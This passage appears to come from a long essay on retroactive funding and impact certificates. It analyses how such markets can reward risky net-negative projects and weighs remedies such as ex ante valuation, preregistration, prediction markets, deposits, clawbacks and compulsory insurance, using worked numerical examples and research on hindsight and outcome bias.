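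The organisers hoped to be paid for the experiment. Lavoie (2012) wrote in the Victoria *Times Colonist* that they had designed it to feed salmon and "pay for it by selling carbon credits". Radio Ecoshock, which broadcast the organisers' press conference, described the same two goals. According to Geoengineering Politics' *Loan Documents Shed Additional Light on HSRC Project* (2012), the company borrowed C$2.5 million from a local credit union, which raised several warnings when it assessed the application.

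It is harder to establish how much the payment mattered. Living Oceans Society (2012), a conservation group that campaigned against the project, released the loan documents and argued that the company had presented the project to its lender as a way to sell carbon credits rather than as serious science. Its director said that a better salmon fishery could not possibly cover repayments of $278,000 a year plus interest. But the Haida Gwaii Observer's *Iron dumping project defended at Wednesday evening meeting* reports that, according to one man at a village meeting, people were still describing both the credits and the returning salmon as ways to recover the money.

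Scientific American's *Can Controversial Ocean Iron Fertilization Save Salmon?* described the project more sympathetically, as an effort to restore salmon, "however flawed", that might also remove some carbon. George insisted that the village had started, owned and run the project. But Geoengineering Monitor's *Iron ocean dump greatest risk is Haida salmon boom* notes that he had tried to sell carbon credits for similar schemes before.

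The credits were therefore part of the plan for repaying the loan, and probably helped to make the project possible. The documents don't show that the village would have refused the project without them, or that George and the villagers wanted the same thing. If the hope of selling credits can help to raise C$2.5 million, a funder's firm promise to buy them could presumably raise more.

The project did not obviously end in disaster. The president of the Vancouver Aquarium expected it to produce valuable data, while the Council of the Haida Nation, the main government on the islands, said it had no part in it. More than a year later, Earth Island Journal's *Impact of Last Year's Rouge Ocean Fertilization Experiment Still Unclear* (2014) reported that abundant autumn salmon runs were helping the company recover its reputation, although the experiment's effects were still unknown. People apparently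 began to think better of the project once the fish came back, even though salmon numbers vary for many reasons and the good runs did not show that dumping the iron had been wise, or even that it had worked.

This case supports two parts of the argument. The prospect of payment for a result can help finance a risky project in shared waters, and good news afterwards can improve the reputation of the people behind it, whether or not they caused the good news. The case does not show that the project was net-negative, and we can't tell from one notorious example how often such things happen.

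### Anthropic's shares

In AI, company shares reward success far more than any prize or certificate does. On 19 November 2026, Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, raising about $81 billion. The shares closed that day at $97.17, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. By comparison, investors put about $50,000 into Manifund's 2024 certificate market.

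The $81 billion gave the company money for future work, while the reward for past success went to existing shareholders, whose shares now had a market price. KSL's *Anthropic surges after biggest IPO on record*, also from the Associated Press, reports that employees would be able to sell stock they had already earned, making many of them millionaires overnight. It also reports that the sale added billions of dollars to chief executive Dario Amodei's fortune.

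People disagree about whether the work behind this reward has made the world safer or more dangerous. Amodei argues that if Anthropic can make the right choices on safety and still be extremely successful, other AI companies will want to do the same. A very profitable company that takes safety seriously could also influence the industry in ways a small charity could not.

Critics of the AI industry fear that AI threatens lives and livelihoods, and the sale gives Anthropic far more money to develop it. The company had already committed, through leases and other deals, to spending $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure over the coming years. If each new leading company makes the others move faster, as Habryka worried after ChatGPT, Anthropic could speed up the development of dangerous AI even while being more careful than its rivals.

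The share price can't settle this disagreement, because investors pay for a share of future profits, which depend on how much customers will spend on Claude and what it costs to run. Shareholders can therefore make a lot of money from a company that does no good. A retro funder would at least try to pay for the good a project had done.

The sale gives some support to both sides of the argument about business. Next to $1.75 trillion, a few million dollars' worth of certificates would hardly change the incentives in AI, at least for work that companies can sell. But people who think the race between AI companies is dangerous can cite the $1.75 trillion as evidence that rewards for success are already too large.

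Anthropic's shareholders also have far more to lose than the holder of a certificate. If one of its models caused $10 billion of damage and the victims could prove it, the company could afford to pay them, and its shares would probably fall. This gives the company a financial reason to prevent such accidents. The incentive stops growing once the damage is large enough to bankrupt the company, and it hardly exists for harm that nobody can trace to a single company, such as a faster race among AI companies.

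## Judging a project by what was known at the start

A foundation usually can't make an investor pay for a disaster, but it can refuse to reward the investor for avoiding one by luck. Drescher's main safeguard for certificate markets is a rule that values a project at the lower of its ex ante value (judged by what was known at the start) and its ex post value (judged by how it turned out). If the lower value is below zero, a retro funder who follows the rule pays nothing.

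Before costs, Alexander's malaria project has an ex ante value of minus $21.25 million and, if the drug works, an ex post value of $5 million. The ex ante value is lower, so the foundation pays nothing, even though malaria has disappeared from Senegal. An investor who knows this in advance can see that funding the project would lose $1 million whether or not the drug works. The seller who financed twenty such projects would have fifteen successes that nobody will buy, and would lose all $20 million.

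Drescher gives the example of a doctor who treats a mild headache with a medicine that has a 99% chance of killing the patient. Even if the patient survives and feels better, the doctor acted terribly.

The rule also works when the bad outcome is human extinction, which an investor who cares only about money can ignore. A foundation that takes the original risk into account will pay nothing even if everyone survives, so the investor can't expect a profit.

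### The rest of Drescher's norm

The rule is part of a longer definition of impact, which Drescher first called "Attributed Impact" and later the "Impact Attribution Norm". She hoped everyone in a certificate market would come to share it. In the discussion under *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, her team summarized it as requiring that an action look "morally good, positive-sum, and non-risky" before anyone takes it.

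In the full version, a retro funder has to count a project's effects on everyone, including animals, future people and people outside the market. Otherwise one charity could sell certificates for protecting predators while another sold certificates for protecting their prey, and funders would pay for both even though the work largely cancelled out.

The funder also has to compare the project with the ordinary course of events, not with what the seller says would have happened. Otherwise, a hacker who attacked blockchains every month could take a month off and sell the benefit of not attacking.

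Finally, the people who issue a certificate have to argue in it that a typical market participant would have expected the project to do good. The funder's job is to look for weaknesses in that argument.

Drescher's team thought most effective altruists would find this rule intuitive, since they already judge actions by their expected consequences. But Ofer and Cotton-Barratt expected some funders to buy impact they liked whether or not it fit the rule, and one such buyer is enough to restore the price of a dangerous certificate. The rule also has difficulties even if every funder tries to follow it.

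### Why the literal rule rejects good long shots

Suppose a project costs $5 million and has a 10% chance of producing $100 million in benefits. If it fails, it does no harm. Its ex ante value is $10 million, or $5 million after costs, so it is well worth doing.

If the project succeeds, its ex post value is $100 million. A foundation that follows the rule literally will pay the lower figure, $10 million. A 10% chance of receiving that is worth $1 million to the investor, who will not spend $5 million to get it.

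The literal rule counts the chance of failure twice, because the reward is reduced to reflect that chance and the investor receives it only if the project succeeds. For a harmless project, the average reward is p × (p × B), but it should be p × B. The lie detector from the first section would go unfunded, because a 25% chance of $125,000 is worth only $31,250 and the project costs $100,000. This is a serious drawback, since Drescher thinks certificates are most useful for long shots by people without a track record.

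A foundation could read the rule more loosely and treat ex ante value as a pass-or-fail test. It would pay nothing for a project that was net-negative at the start, and it would pay the full benefit of any other project that succeeded. The long shot would then earn $100 million, and the malaria drug would earn nothing.

But investors in projects that pass would still ignore harm. Suppose the malaria drug's side effects would cost $5 million instead of $100 million, so the project passes. The $200,000 safety trial would prevent an average of $1.25 million in harm, but the investor would skip it because the reward is $5 million with or without the trial.

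### A reward that matches ex ante value

Simple algebra gives a reward that avoids both problems. The foundation pays only for successes, so it needs a reward R whose average equals the project's ex ante value:

p × R = p × B − (1 − p) × H.

Dividing by p gives

R = B − H × (1 − p) ÷ p.

If R is below zero, the foundation pays nothing. This formula, which Drescher does not propose, only calculates what a funder would have to pay for the investor's interests to match everyone else's.

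For the malaria drug, the deduction is $100 million × 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or $33.3 million. This is far more than the $5 million benefit, so the reward is zero. For the harmless long shot, H is zero, so the reward is the full $100 million. The investor then spends $5 million and expects to receive $10 million, an average profit of $5 million, which equals the project's worth.

The table shows what would happen to the malaria project with different amounts of harm, in millions of dollars:

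| Harm if the project fails | Reward under the literal rule | Investor's average profit | Reward under the formula | Investor's average profit | Average value to the world, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.75 | 1.81 | 5.00 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 0.88 | 3.33 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 11 | 1.00 | −0.25 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 | −2.25 |
| 100 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 | −22.25 |

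Under the formula, the investor's profit equals the value to the world whenever the project is worth doing. The formula also gives the investor a reason to take precautions. With $5 million of possible harm, the safety trial raises the reward from $3.33 million to $5 million, and the average profit from $1.5 million to $2.55 million. The $1.05 million gain in average profit equals the harm prevented minus the cost of the trial. For this to work, the foundation has to check whether anyone ran the trial.

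Many projects can also fail harmlessly. For these projects, the foundation deducts the average harm divided by the chance of success. If the lie detector has a 5% chance of causing $1 million of damage, the average harm is $50,000. Dividing that by the 25% chance of success gives a deduction of $200,000, which leaves a reward of $300,000. A 25% chance of $300,000 is worth $75,000, so the investor declines, which is the right decision because the project is now slightly net-negative.

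When H is zero, the formula doesn't contain p. A foundation that is satisfied that a project could not have done serious harm can pay for the benefit and leave all the forecasting to investors. The literal rule would require the foundation to estimate the original chance of success even for a harmless project.

For dangerous long shots, though, small mistakes about p greatly change the reward. If a project either succeeds or does harm, and its chance of success was 10%, each dollar of possible harm takes $9 off the reward. A foundation that puts the chance at 20% will deduct only $4. Each of these rewards depends on someone estimating the original odds after learning that the project succeeded.

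### How wrong the evaluators can be

Suppose that the foundation knows the benefit and the possible harm of the malaria drug, but has to estimate the risk of cancer. If its estimate is q, the ex ante value it calculates, in millions of dollars, is

5 × (1 − q) − 100 × q = 5 − 105q.

Under the literal rule, this is also the reward. The investor has a 75% chance of receiving it and will go ahead if

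0.75 × (5 − 105q) > 1,

which means that q must be below about 3.5%. The formula gives almost the same limit. So the malaria gamble pays again if success leads the evaluators to remember a 25% risk as one of 3.5%, a seventh of its true size. This would be an astonishing mistake if the foundation had the results of a clinical study in front of it. It would be much less surprising if nobody had ever written down a figure.

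The investment can be profitable on average even if the foundation will probably not make this mistake. If the foundation will either forget the risk completely and pay $5 million or remember it and pay nothing, the chance of forgetting only has to exceed 27%.

Ofer pointed out a related problem. Investors can't perfectly predict how evaluators will later estimate ex ante value, and they profit when the estimate is too high but don't lose more when it is too low. Suppose the evaluators are equally likely to put the cancer risk at 0% or at 50%, which is right on average. The first estimate leads to a $5 million reward and the second to no reward, so the investor expects to receive 0.75 × 0.5 × $5 million, or $1.875 million, for a $1 million stake. Evaluators therefore need to be consistent as well as unbiased.

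A success is some evidence about the original risk. Suppose experts thought in January that the drug's risk of causing cancer was equally likely to be 25% or 1%, an average of 13%. If the drug then causes no cancer, the lower figure becomes more likely, and the average falls to about 11%. An honest evaluator would learn only a little from one success, and would still judge the project's ex ante value by the experts' January figure of 13%.

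The outcome can be more informative if the researchers knew something that the evaluators don't. For example, they may have already tested a drug on animals and never published the results. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, give this as a good reason to take outcomes into account. If people know only that a decision ended badly, they can reasonably suspect that it was a bad decision. That suspicion is no longer justified once the evaluator has all the information the decision-maker had.

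Courts face the same question when they decide whether a jury should hear how a decision turned out. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that they answer it haphazardly, only sometimes accepting the outcome as evidence of the original probability. A foundation would also have to decide case by case, unless it insisted on seeing the researchers' records.

### Experiments with surgeons and a drawbridge

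Psychologists distinguish two ways that results distort judgement. Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more likely than it did beforehand, so it would make the foundation misremember the malaria drug's 25% risk. Outcome bias makes a decision seem better or worse because of how it turned out, even when everyone knows the odds. It could make the foundation pay even with the 25% risk written on the first page of the file.

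Baron and Hershey tested for outcome bias by asking 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition. An operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Students read that the physician operated successfully. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, they read the same story, except that the man died.

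Students rated the physician 0.85 on average after the success and −0.05 after the death. Across all the matching cases, ratings were 0.70 higher after a success. Many students remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the real effect was probably larger. Students who were asked whether outcomes should affect their ratings said they should not.

The sample was tiny, but a much larger replication confirmed the result. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) gave the heart-surgery case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. On average, they rated the decision 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists no other replications in its entry *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*.

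Most participants thought the outcome should count, with average answers above 4 on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). Only 44 thought they should ignore it, and even they rated the decision higher after a success (1.71 on average) than after a failure (0.96). Drescher's norm apparently isn't intuitive to the general public, though it may be to effective altruists.

The replication had no group that rated the decision without knowing the outcome, so the gap may come mostly from people being too harsh after a death. This limits what a retroactive funder can learn from it, because a foundation that pays only for successes needs to know how much success inflates its opinion.

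The operation was also a good gamble, because it raised the man's expected remaining life from about ten years to 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 years. The malaria drug was a bad gamble that turned out well. Lewis and Simmons (2019), summarising earlier research, write that people judge unwise decisions positively when the results are good, and cite evidence of this outcome bias in several kinds of decision.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, studied how people judge precautions. They played each of 76 Stanford students one of three half-hour recordings. In the first, a city committee was deciding whether to pay someone to operate a drawbridge during the winter, in case ice and debris collected under it and caused a flood. In the second, the city had decided not to, the flood had happened, and the owner of a damaged bakery was suing. The evidence was otherwise the same. All the students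 had to apply a standard test from negligence law, under which a precaution is necessary if it costs less than the possible damage multiplied by its probability.

According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), 24% of the students who didn't know about the flood thought the city should hire the operator, while 56.9% of those who knew thought it should have. The students who knew also gave higher estimates of the flood's probability. Hindsight affected their judgments even though they had the negligence test, which compares a cost with an expected harm, much as a retro funder would.

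In the third recording, the judge warned about hindsight and told listeners to think about other ways events could have turned out, but this made no significant difference. Kamin and Rachlinski list other methods that had failed, including telling people to try harder and paying them for unbiased answers. Asking people to imagine other outcomes had helped somewhat in earlier studies, but nothing had removed the bias completely.

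Bigus and Georgiou describe similar results from later research on negligence, with a larger bias when the outcome is more severe. Harsher judgment of projects that end badly would make no difference under Drescher's rule, because those projects earn nothing anyway. Her rule is vulnerable to the opposite mistake, in which people assume there was never much danger because no disaster happened.

### Near misses that look like successes

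Research on near misses is closer to a retro funder's situation. In Dillon and Tinsley (2008), *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, participants rated a manager whose decisions led to a successful space mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success. Both students and NASA staff and contractors made this mistake.

In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same information about how often failures occurred, but told only one group about a near miss. That group felt safer and chose the riskier option more often.

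Professional experience may not help much. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) reports on research into floods and hurricanes by the same two researchers and Matthew Cronin. Both professional risk experts and the public took fewer precautions against the next disaster if they had narrowly escaped damage, for example because a tree happened to fall in the right direction.

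The researcher in the third section used a badly protected server to store a model that lies well. If a year passes without a theft, she and her colleagues may come to believe that the server is safe enough. The foundation might ask them in December how risky it was to keep the model there, and they could sincerely give an estimate that is far too low.

How people describe the event seems to matter. A later study by the same three researchers, which the security writer Bruce Schneier discussed in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), found that people underestimate danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, while seeing it as a disaster that almost happened has the opposite effect. A foundation could therefore ask every applicant to describe the worst thing that nearly went wrong, although applicants have a strong incentive to say that nothing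 did.

### Suspiciously good results

An unusually large success can be a reason to doubt the skill behind it. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu argued in 2012 that the very best performers in a field may be less able than those just below them, if extreme results depend mostly on luck and risk-taking.

Suppose there are 90 careful research teams and 10 reckless ones. Every team has a 10% chance of a useful result worth $1 million. A careful team also has a 0.1% chance of a breakthrough worth $10 million, and a reckless team has a 5% chance. The reckless teams will produce only 10% of the useful results but about 85% of the breakthroughs.

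A foundation that sees a $10 million breakthrough should look harder for risks the team took, rather than conclude that the team must have been excellent. Outcome bias makes evaluators less likely to look for those risks, because the best results create the most goodwill and also earn the largest rewards.

Whether a breakthrough suggests recklessness depends on how people achieve breakthroughs in that field. If 90% of teams were careful and had the same 5% chance of success as the reckless teams, they would make 90% of the breakthroughs. It would be foolish to treat a good proof in mathematics as evidence of recklessness. The suspicion is more reasonable when a dangerous shortcut is available, such as testing a drug on a whole country without a safety trial.

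### Writing the odds down first

The obvious remedy is to record the odds before anyone knows the result. In preregistration, people publish a plan for a project before they start. A reader who had argued with Ofer about impact markets came to think that preregistration was what these markets lacked. A retro funder could look at the original plan and tell the investor, "you shouldn't have funded this plan".

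Preregistration also makes it harder to invent a success afterwards. Drescher imagines someone who secretly builds many impressive machines that do nothing, waits for a hurricane to change course, and then claims that the nearest machine turned it away. If they had to register every machine in advance, buyers would see all the hurricanes that didn't change course.

But a registered plan lists only the risks its writers noticed and chose to mention. The malaria investor would happily register a plan with a 1% risk of side effects. Drescher replies that if a risk is hidden well enough, a foundation making a prospective grant would miss it too. This is right about risks nobody could have known about, which don't count towards ex ante value anyway. It is less convincing when the investor has a financial reason to keep a known risk out of the plan.

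The economist Philip Trammell suggested getting the odds from someone other than the applicant. When a team registers a project, it would also open a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out according to what happens. If a contract pays $1 when an event occurs and sells for 25 cents, traders think the event has about a 25% chance. A retro funder could look up the prices from before the work began and use them to correct for hindsight.

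Trammell proposed that traders forecast the project's impact as defined by Drescher's norm. Somebody would have to decide later what the impact had been, and if traders expected that person to overlook a near miss, they would ignore the risk too. A contract on a plain fact would avoid this. For the malaria drug, it could pay if cancer rates in Senegal rise by a stated amount within ten years. But someone has to think of the harm in advance to write the contract, and nobody could collect on one that pays out if humans go extinct.

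Investors would also have a reason to manipulate the price. Suppose the malaria investor wants the foundation to find a record of a 2% cancer risk. If the foundation believed that record, it would pay $2.9 million for a success under the literal rule, and the investor would make an average profit of about $1.2 million. To keep the price at 2 cents, the investor has to sell contracts to anyone who wants them. Each is really worth 25 cents, so the investor loses an average of 23 cents on each. The manipulation stops being profitable after about 5.1 million contracts.

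Informed traders could buy that many for roughly $100,000, which is small compared with the harm they would help to prevent, but twice what investors put into all 12 projects in Manifund's 2024 certificate market. Trammell's idea is promising for large projects that attract a lot of attention, but much weaker for the small, obscure ones that certificates are supposed to help.

It also works better for some kinds of hidden harm than others. An early forecast that criminals would steal the researcher's model would help a foundation recognise a near miss. A contract on whether her work will speed up AI capabilities would be almost impossible to settle, as the dispute between Christiano and Habryka over human feedback suggests.

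Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials so that jurors decide whether someone was negligent without knowing the outcome. They thought this might be the only complete cure for hindsight bias, but very hard to carry out, because jurors can guess from the lawsuit that there was an accident. A foundation could try something simpler. It could mix the original plans of successful and failed projects and ask outside reviewers to estimate the risks of each, without saying which had worked. This would cost little and be fairly reliable for obscure projects. It would fail for a famous success, since every qualified reviewer would already know about it.

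### A safe project that becomes a dangerous one

Even a perfect record of what people knew at the start may be useless if the team later changes its plans. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt noted that a naive version of the rule would encourage people to start a safe project and later add a high-risk, high-reward component.

Suppose a charity registers a harmless plan in January to reduce malaria in Senegal, with an ex ante value of $2 million. By June the plan has clearly failed, so the charity spends $1 million on Alexander's drug instead, and the drug works. In December the foundation pays the lower of the January value, $2 million, and the final value, $5 million. In June the charity had a 75% chance of receiving that $2 million. Its expected payment was therefore $1.5 million, which exceeded the drug's $1 million cost and made switching profitable in expectation.

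Drescher answered that a certificate covers only the project it describes. Her example is someone who promises to hand out 1,000 vegan leaflets at a London station, decides that leaflets don't work, and blows up a slaughterhouse instead. The certificate is for the leaflets, so no retro funder would pay for the explosion.

Ofer replied that many certificates would be much vaguer, especially if they covered founding an organisation without listing what it would do. Drescher agreed that such certificates were a bad idea. Her preference for papers and books, which have a clear beginning and end, closes much of the loophole but also excludes a lot of what AI safety organisations do.

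It doesn't close the loophole completely, because a certificate for a paper can omit the method. The lie-detector researcher could register a paper based on small, harmless models and decide halfway through that she needs to train a model that lies well. The finished paper would still match the title on the certificate.

Ofer suggested a stricter rule, under which a project is worth the lowest value experts would have given it at any time between the start and the evaluation. In the malaria example, the foundation would also consider June, when the charity switched to a project worth minus $21.25 million, so it would pay nothing.

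Taken literally, this rule would judge a project by its lowest estimate, which would be unfair to good projects. If experts make twelve monthly estimates, the lowest will usually be too low, even if each is right on average. A false alarm in August could eliminate the reward for a project that everybody considered excellent in July and September. It would make more sense to check only when the team made a major decision, and to require a new registration each time. That is manageable for a drug trial, but AI researchers may change direction every few weeks and often can't say in advance what they will discover, so their early plans reveal much less about the risks they eventually took.

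### Work for the funder again

Alexander thought retro funders should take possible harm into account, but he noted in *Impact Markets* that this "softens the benefit" of paying for results, which was supposed to spare funders such judgements. He took some comfort in thinking it should be somewhat easier to tell whether a project could have had bad effects than to predict whether it would work.

A retro funder would still save much of the work of evaluation. If one project in ten succeeds, a foundation that makes grants has to examine a hundred plans to find ten successes, while a retro funder has to examine the risks of only those ten. Even if each review took as long as a whole grant application, the retro funder would do a tenth of the work. Investors would do most of the rest, because anyone who expects a strict review will look for possible harm before risking money.

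The savings shrink when the risks are hard to judge. Toxicologists could tell the foundation a good deal about the malaria drug. For research that might speed up AI or help someone build a weapon, the foundation would need people who understand the field as well as the researchers do. Ofer thinks often nobody can make the judgement reliably. If the foundation could estimate both the benefits and the dangers of such work in advance, it would have less reason to wait for the result, because it could have made a good grant in January. Otherwise, it will have to hire people who can make those estimates, or leave the judgement to someone with money at stake, such as an insurer.

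## Making participants pay when a project does harm

Downside liability is any arrangement that makes a project's participants pay if it does harm. Insurance is one kind. An insurer that would have to pay for the cancer in Senegal would study the malaria drug carefully before covering it. Drescher's rule only withholds the reward for a lucky gamble, so the foundation has to work out how risky a project looked before it began. With downside liability, the investor expects to pay if the project ends in disaster, and the foundation only needs to find out whether the project did harm and how much.

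### How large a deposit would have to be

A commenter on *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* proposed requiring a deposit from anyone who wants a project to qualify for retroactive rewards. If a retro funder later decides that the project did more harm than good, the funder destroys the deposit. Otherwise the participants get it back.

Alexander's malaria investor expects to make $2.75 million and has a 25% chance of causing a disaster. If the investor lost a deposit D after a disaster, the average loss would be 0.25 × D, so the gamble would stop being profitable once D was above $11 million, 11 times the project's $1 million cost.

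This assumes that the funder always notices the cancer and traces it to the drug. If the chance of that is t, the deposit has to satisfy

D > (p × B − c) ÷ ((1 − p) × t).

The deposit must be above $22 million if the funder traces the harm only half the time, and above $110 million if it traces the harm one time in ten.

A much smaller deposit would be enough to make the investor take a cheap precaution. If the deposit is above $800,000, a 25% chance of losing it costs more on average than the $200,000 safety trial that would reveal the cancer. The investor would run the trial and expect to make $2.55 million, and nobody would get cancer. The foundation wouldn't need to check whether the trial took place, which it would have to do if it judged the project by its original risk.

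Taking the whole deposit for any harm, however small, would stop some projects that are worth doing. The commenter who proposed the deposit also suggested a version in which the fine would be proportional to the harm. This table compares the two approaches for the malaria project with a $12 million deposit, in millions of dollars:

| Harm if the project fails | Investor's average profit, losing the whole deposit | Investor's average profit, paying for the harm up to $12 million | Average value to the world, after costs |
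|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| 5 | −0.25 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 11 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −2.25 |
| 100 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −22.25 |

The proportional fine never makes a net-negative project profitable here, but it comes close in the last row. An investor who thought the risk of cancer was 20% instead of 25% would expect a profit of $600,000 and go ahead. If the investor had to pay the full $100 million, they would turn the project down even with the same mistaken estimate.

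The commenter originally proposed starting with a small deposit and raising it slowly until few net-negative projects remained. That could work for harms that are common and easy to see. But if each project has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, a funder could reward hundreds of them and not learn that the deposit was too small until a disaster happened.

The same commenter warned that a deposit set too high would discourage projects that are risky but good. It can also discourage harmless ones. If the cancer might take ten years to appear, the foundation has to keep the deposit for ten years. An investor who could have earned three percentage points more elsewhere loses $360,000 a year on a $12 million deposit. The total loss of $3.6 million is more than the expected profit on a malaria drug with no side effects.

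Mistaken findings of harm add to the cost. The lie-detector project earns an average of $25,000. If it required a $1 million deposit, a 2.5% chance that the foundation would wrongly blame it for harm would cancel out that average profit. Most independent researchers also don't have $1 million to deposit.

### Deductions, clawbacks and debts

Instead of asking for money in advance, a funder could deduct the harm from what it owes the same people for other projects. The seller with twenty malaria gambles would be owed $75 million for fifteen successes but would have caused $500 million of harm. A foundation that deducted the harm would pay nothing, and the seller would lose the $20 million it had spent, so spreading money over many gambles would no longer protect it.

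But the seller could finance each drug through a separate company, and the foundation would then have to discover that the same person owned all twenty companies. Deductions also can't penalize somebody working on a first project, who has no other rewards to lose. And they require other retro funders to cooperate, since the seller can take the fifteen successes to a foundation that doesn't ask about the five disasters.

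A clawback, or right to recover past payments, is useful when harm appears late. In the version of the malaria project where any cancer appears only after ten years, the investor is certain to make a profit of $4 million. If the foundation could recover its $5 million in the quarter of cases where cancer appeared, the average profit would fall to $2.75 million. That is the same as in the original gamble, and still a good reason for the investor to go ahead.

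A clawback can never take more than the funder paid. At best, it treats harm that appears after the reward is paid like harm that appears before, so the investor ends up with no reward but doesn't have to pay for the damage. It also depends on the recipient still having the money, and a researcher who won a prize ten years ago has probably spent it.

Another commenter proposed that if a project helped to cause a catastrophe, its certificates should become debts. Whoever held the malaria certificate would receive $5 million if the drug worked and owe $100 million if it caused cancer. Before anyone knew the result, the certificate would be worth 0.75 × $5 million − 0.25 × $100 million = −$21.25 million, which is the project's ex ante value before costs. Nobody would accept it without a large payment, so the market price would then reflect the possible harm.

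This commenter thought enforcing such debts would require real names and ordinary courts. A blockchain contract can take only money already locked into it, while a court can order someone to sell a house or hand over part of their future income. Even so, the investor could pay a penniless stranger $10,000 to hold the certificate and keep an option to buy it back cheaply if the drug worked. To prevent this, the original owners would have to remain responsible for the debt, or every buyer would have to prove they could pay it.

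### Betting against a harmful project

Drescher hoped that short sellers would make dangerous projects less attractive to investors. A short seller borrows a certificate, sells it and has to buy it back later, so they make money if the price falls.

Ofer used an example to show why this would fail. A net-negative project has a 10% chance of turning out well, in which case its certificates will be worth $1 million. Otherwise they will be worth nothing. The correct price today is therefore $100,000, however much damage a failure would do.

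Suppose a short seller is so appalled by the project that they sell a certificate at $80,000. Nine times out of ten they keep the $80,000, and the other time they have to pay $1 million for the certificate and lose $920,000. The average result is 0.9 × $80,000 − 0.1 × $920,000 = −$20,000. Investors would buy at $80,000 until the price returned to $100,000. The short seller loses money on average despite being right about the project, because the price is a forecast of the reward, and the reward doesn't depend on the harm.

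Short selling gives people a reason to look for hidden dangers. Someone who finds one could sell at $100,000, publish the evidence, and buy back at $20,000 if most retro funders then decide not to pay. Drescher expected short sellers to publish such exposés, but also saw that people could profit by spreading false fears about good charities. An honest exposé is profitable only if retro funders refuse to reward lucky gambles, so short selling could help enforce Drescher's rule but couldn't replace it.

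### Why Bob has to buy insurance first

To set a deposit, somebody has to estimate how much harm each project could do. One person who replied to the deposit proposal objected that certificates were supposed to leave such forecasts to people with money at stake, and suggested that everyone who sells a certificate should have insurance that pays the full cost of any harm. Insurers would forecast the harm, and a trusted board would measure it on the rare occasions when it occurred.

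For the malaria drug, a fair premium would be 25% of $100 million, or $25 million. The investor would then expect to lose $22.25 million, the same amount the world would lose on average from the project. An insurer would charge far less if the investor agreed to run the safety trial and abandon the drug if it caused cancer.

The timing of the insurance purchase is crucial. The same commenter imagined a man called Bob whose project has a 50% chance of saving one life and a 50% chance of killing two people. Suppose the retro funder and the insurer both value a life at $1 million. Bob's expected reward is $500,000. If he buys insurance at the start, a fair premium is half of $2 million, or $1 million, so he expects to lose $500,000 and doesn't go ahead.

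Now suppose that Bob needs insurance only when he sells the certificate. If he has killed two people, he has nothing to sell and doesn't need a policy. If he has saved a life, every insurer can see that nobody died and will charge him almost nothing. So he collects $1 million half the time and never pays for the deaths.

Bob therefore has to buy the policy before he starts. The commenter admitted that this was a lot to ask, since few people begin a project expecting to sell the credit for it. The requirement would exclude most of the existing research that the Corrigibility Research Fund has rewarded, because the researchers had no reason to insure it. The lack of insurance matters less when nobody expected the prize, because the prize can't have encouraged anyone to take a risk. But after a few rounds of prizes, researchers will expect the next one.

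Small projects might not be worth insuring. If a specialist charged $30,000 to assess the lie detector, the fee would exceed the project's average profit of $25,000. Investors in small, obscure projects are supposed to save money by relying on personal knowledge that a specialist would have to acquire.

Insurers can also be too optimistic. Suppose nine insurers want $25 million to cover the malaria drug, but a tenth thinks the risk of cancer is only 1% and asks for $1 million. The investor will choose the tenth and expect a profit of $1.75 million. An insurer that underestimated the risk of rare catastrophes could collect premiums for decades, whereas one that made such mistakes about cars would soon go out of business.

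Some insurers might knowingly charge too little. A company with $10 million that promises to cover $100 million disasters can pay its owners generously until the first disaster, like the unskilled fund manager in Foster and Young's example. Somebody would have to make sure that insurers could pay. One suggestion in the discussion was to require insurers to own enough certificates of beneficial projects to outweigh the harmful projects they had insured.

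### Harm that nobody can pay for

The economist Steven Shavell analysed a general limit on liability in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). People are judgment-proof if they can't pay what they owe for the harm they cause. Someone with $1 million who has a 10% chance of causing $10 million of harm imposes an average loss of $1 million on others. But she can lose only what she has, so her own average loss is $100,000. She will refuse to spend $200,000 on a precaution that would remove the risk.

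She won't buy full insurance voluntarily either, because a fair premium would cost $1 million and protect her from an average loss of only $100,000. The people who most need liability insurance therefore have the least reason to buy it, which is a strong argument for making it compulsory.

Shavell returned to the problem in 2005 and compared compulsory insurance with a rule that people must have a minimum amount of wealth to take part in a risky activity. A large deposit works like that rule. It keeps out careful people who aren't rich, even when their work would be worth the risk. Compulsory insurance lets them in, and it encourages care if insurers can see how careful each customer is. Otherwise, fully insured people have little reason to be careful.

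An insurer could inspect the badly protected server where the lie-detector researcher keeps her model, and refuse to cover her until she secures it. Her judgement about which results are too dangerous to publish would be much harder to inspect.

Some harms are too large for even insurers to cover. Owners of American nuclear power stations must carry insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a common fund, but federal law limits the total to roughly $16 billion. An engineered pandemic could easily cost a thousand times that. No investor or insurance company could pay that much, even if the law required more insurance.

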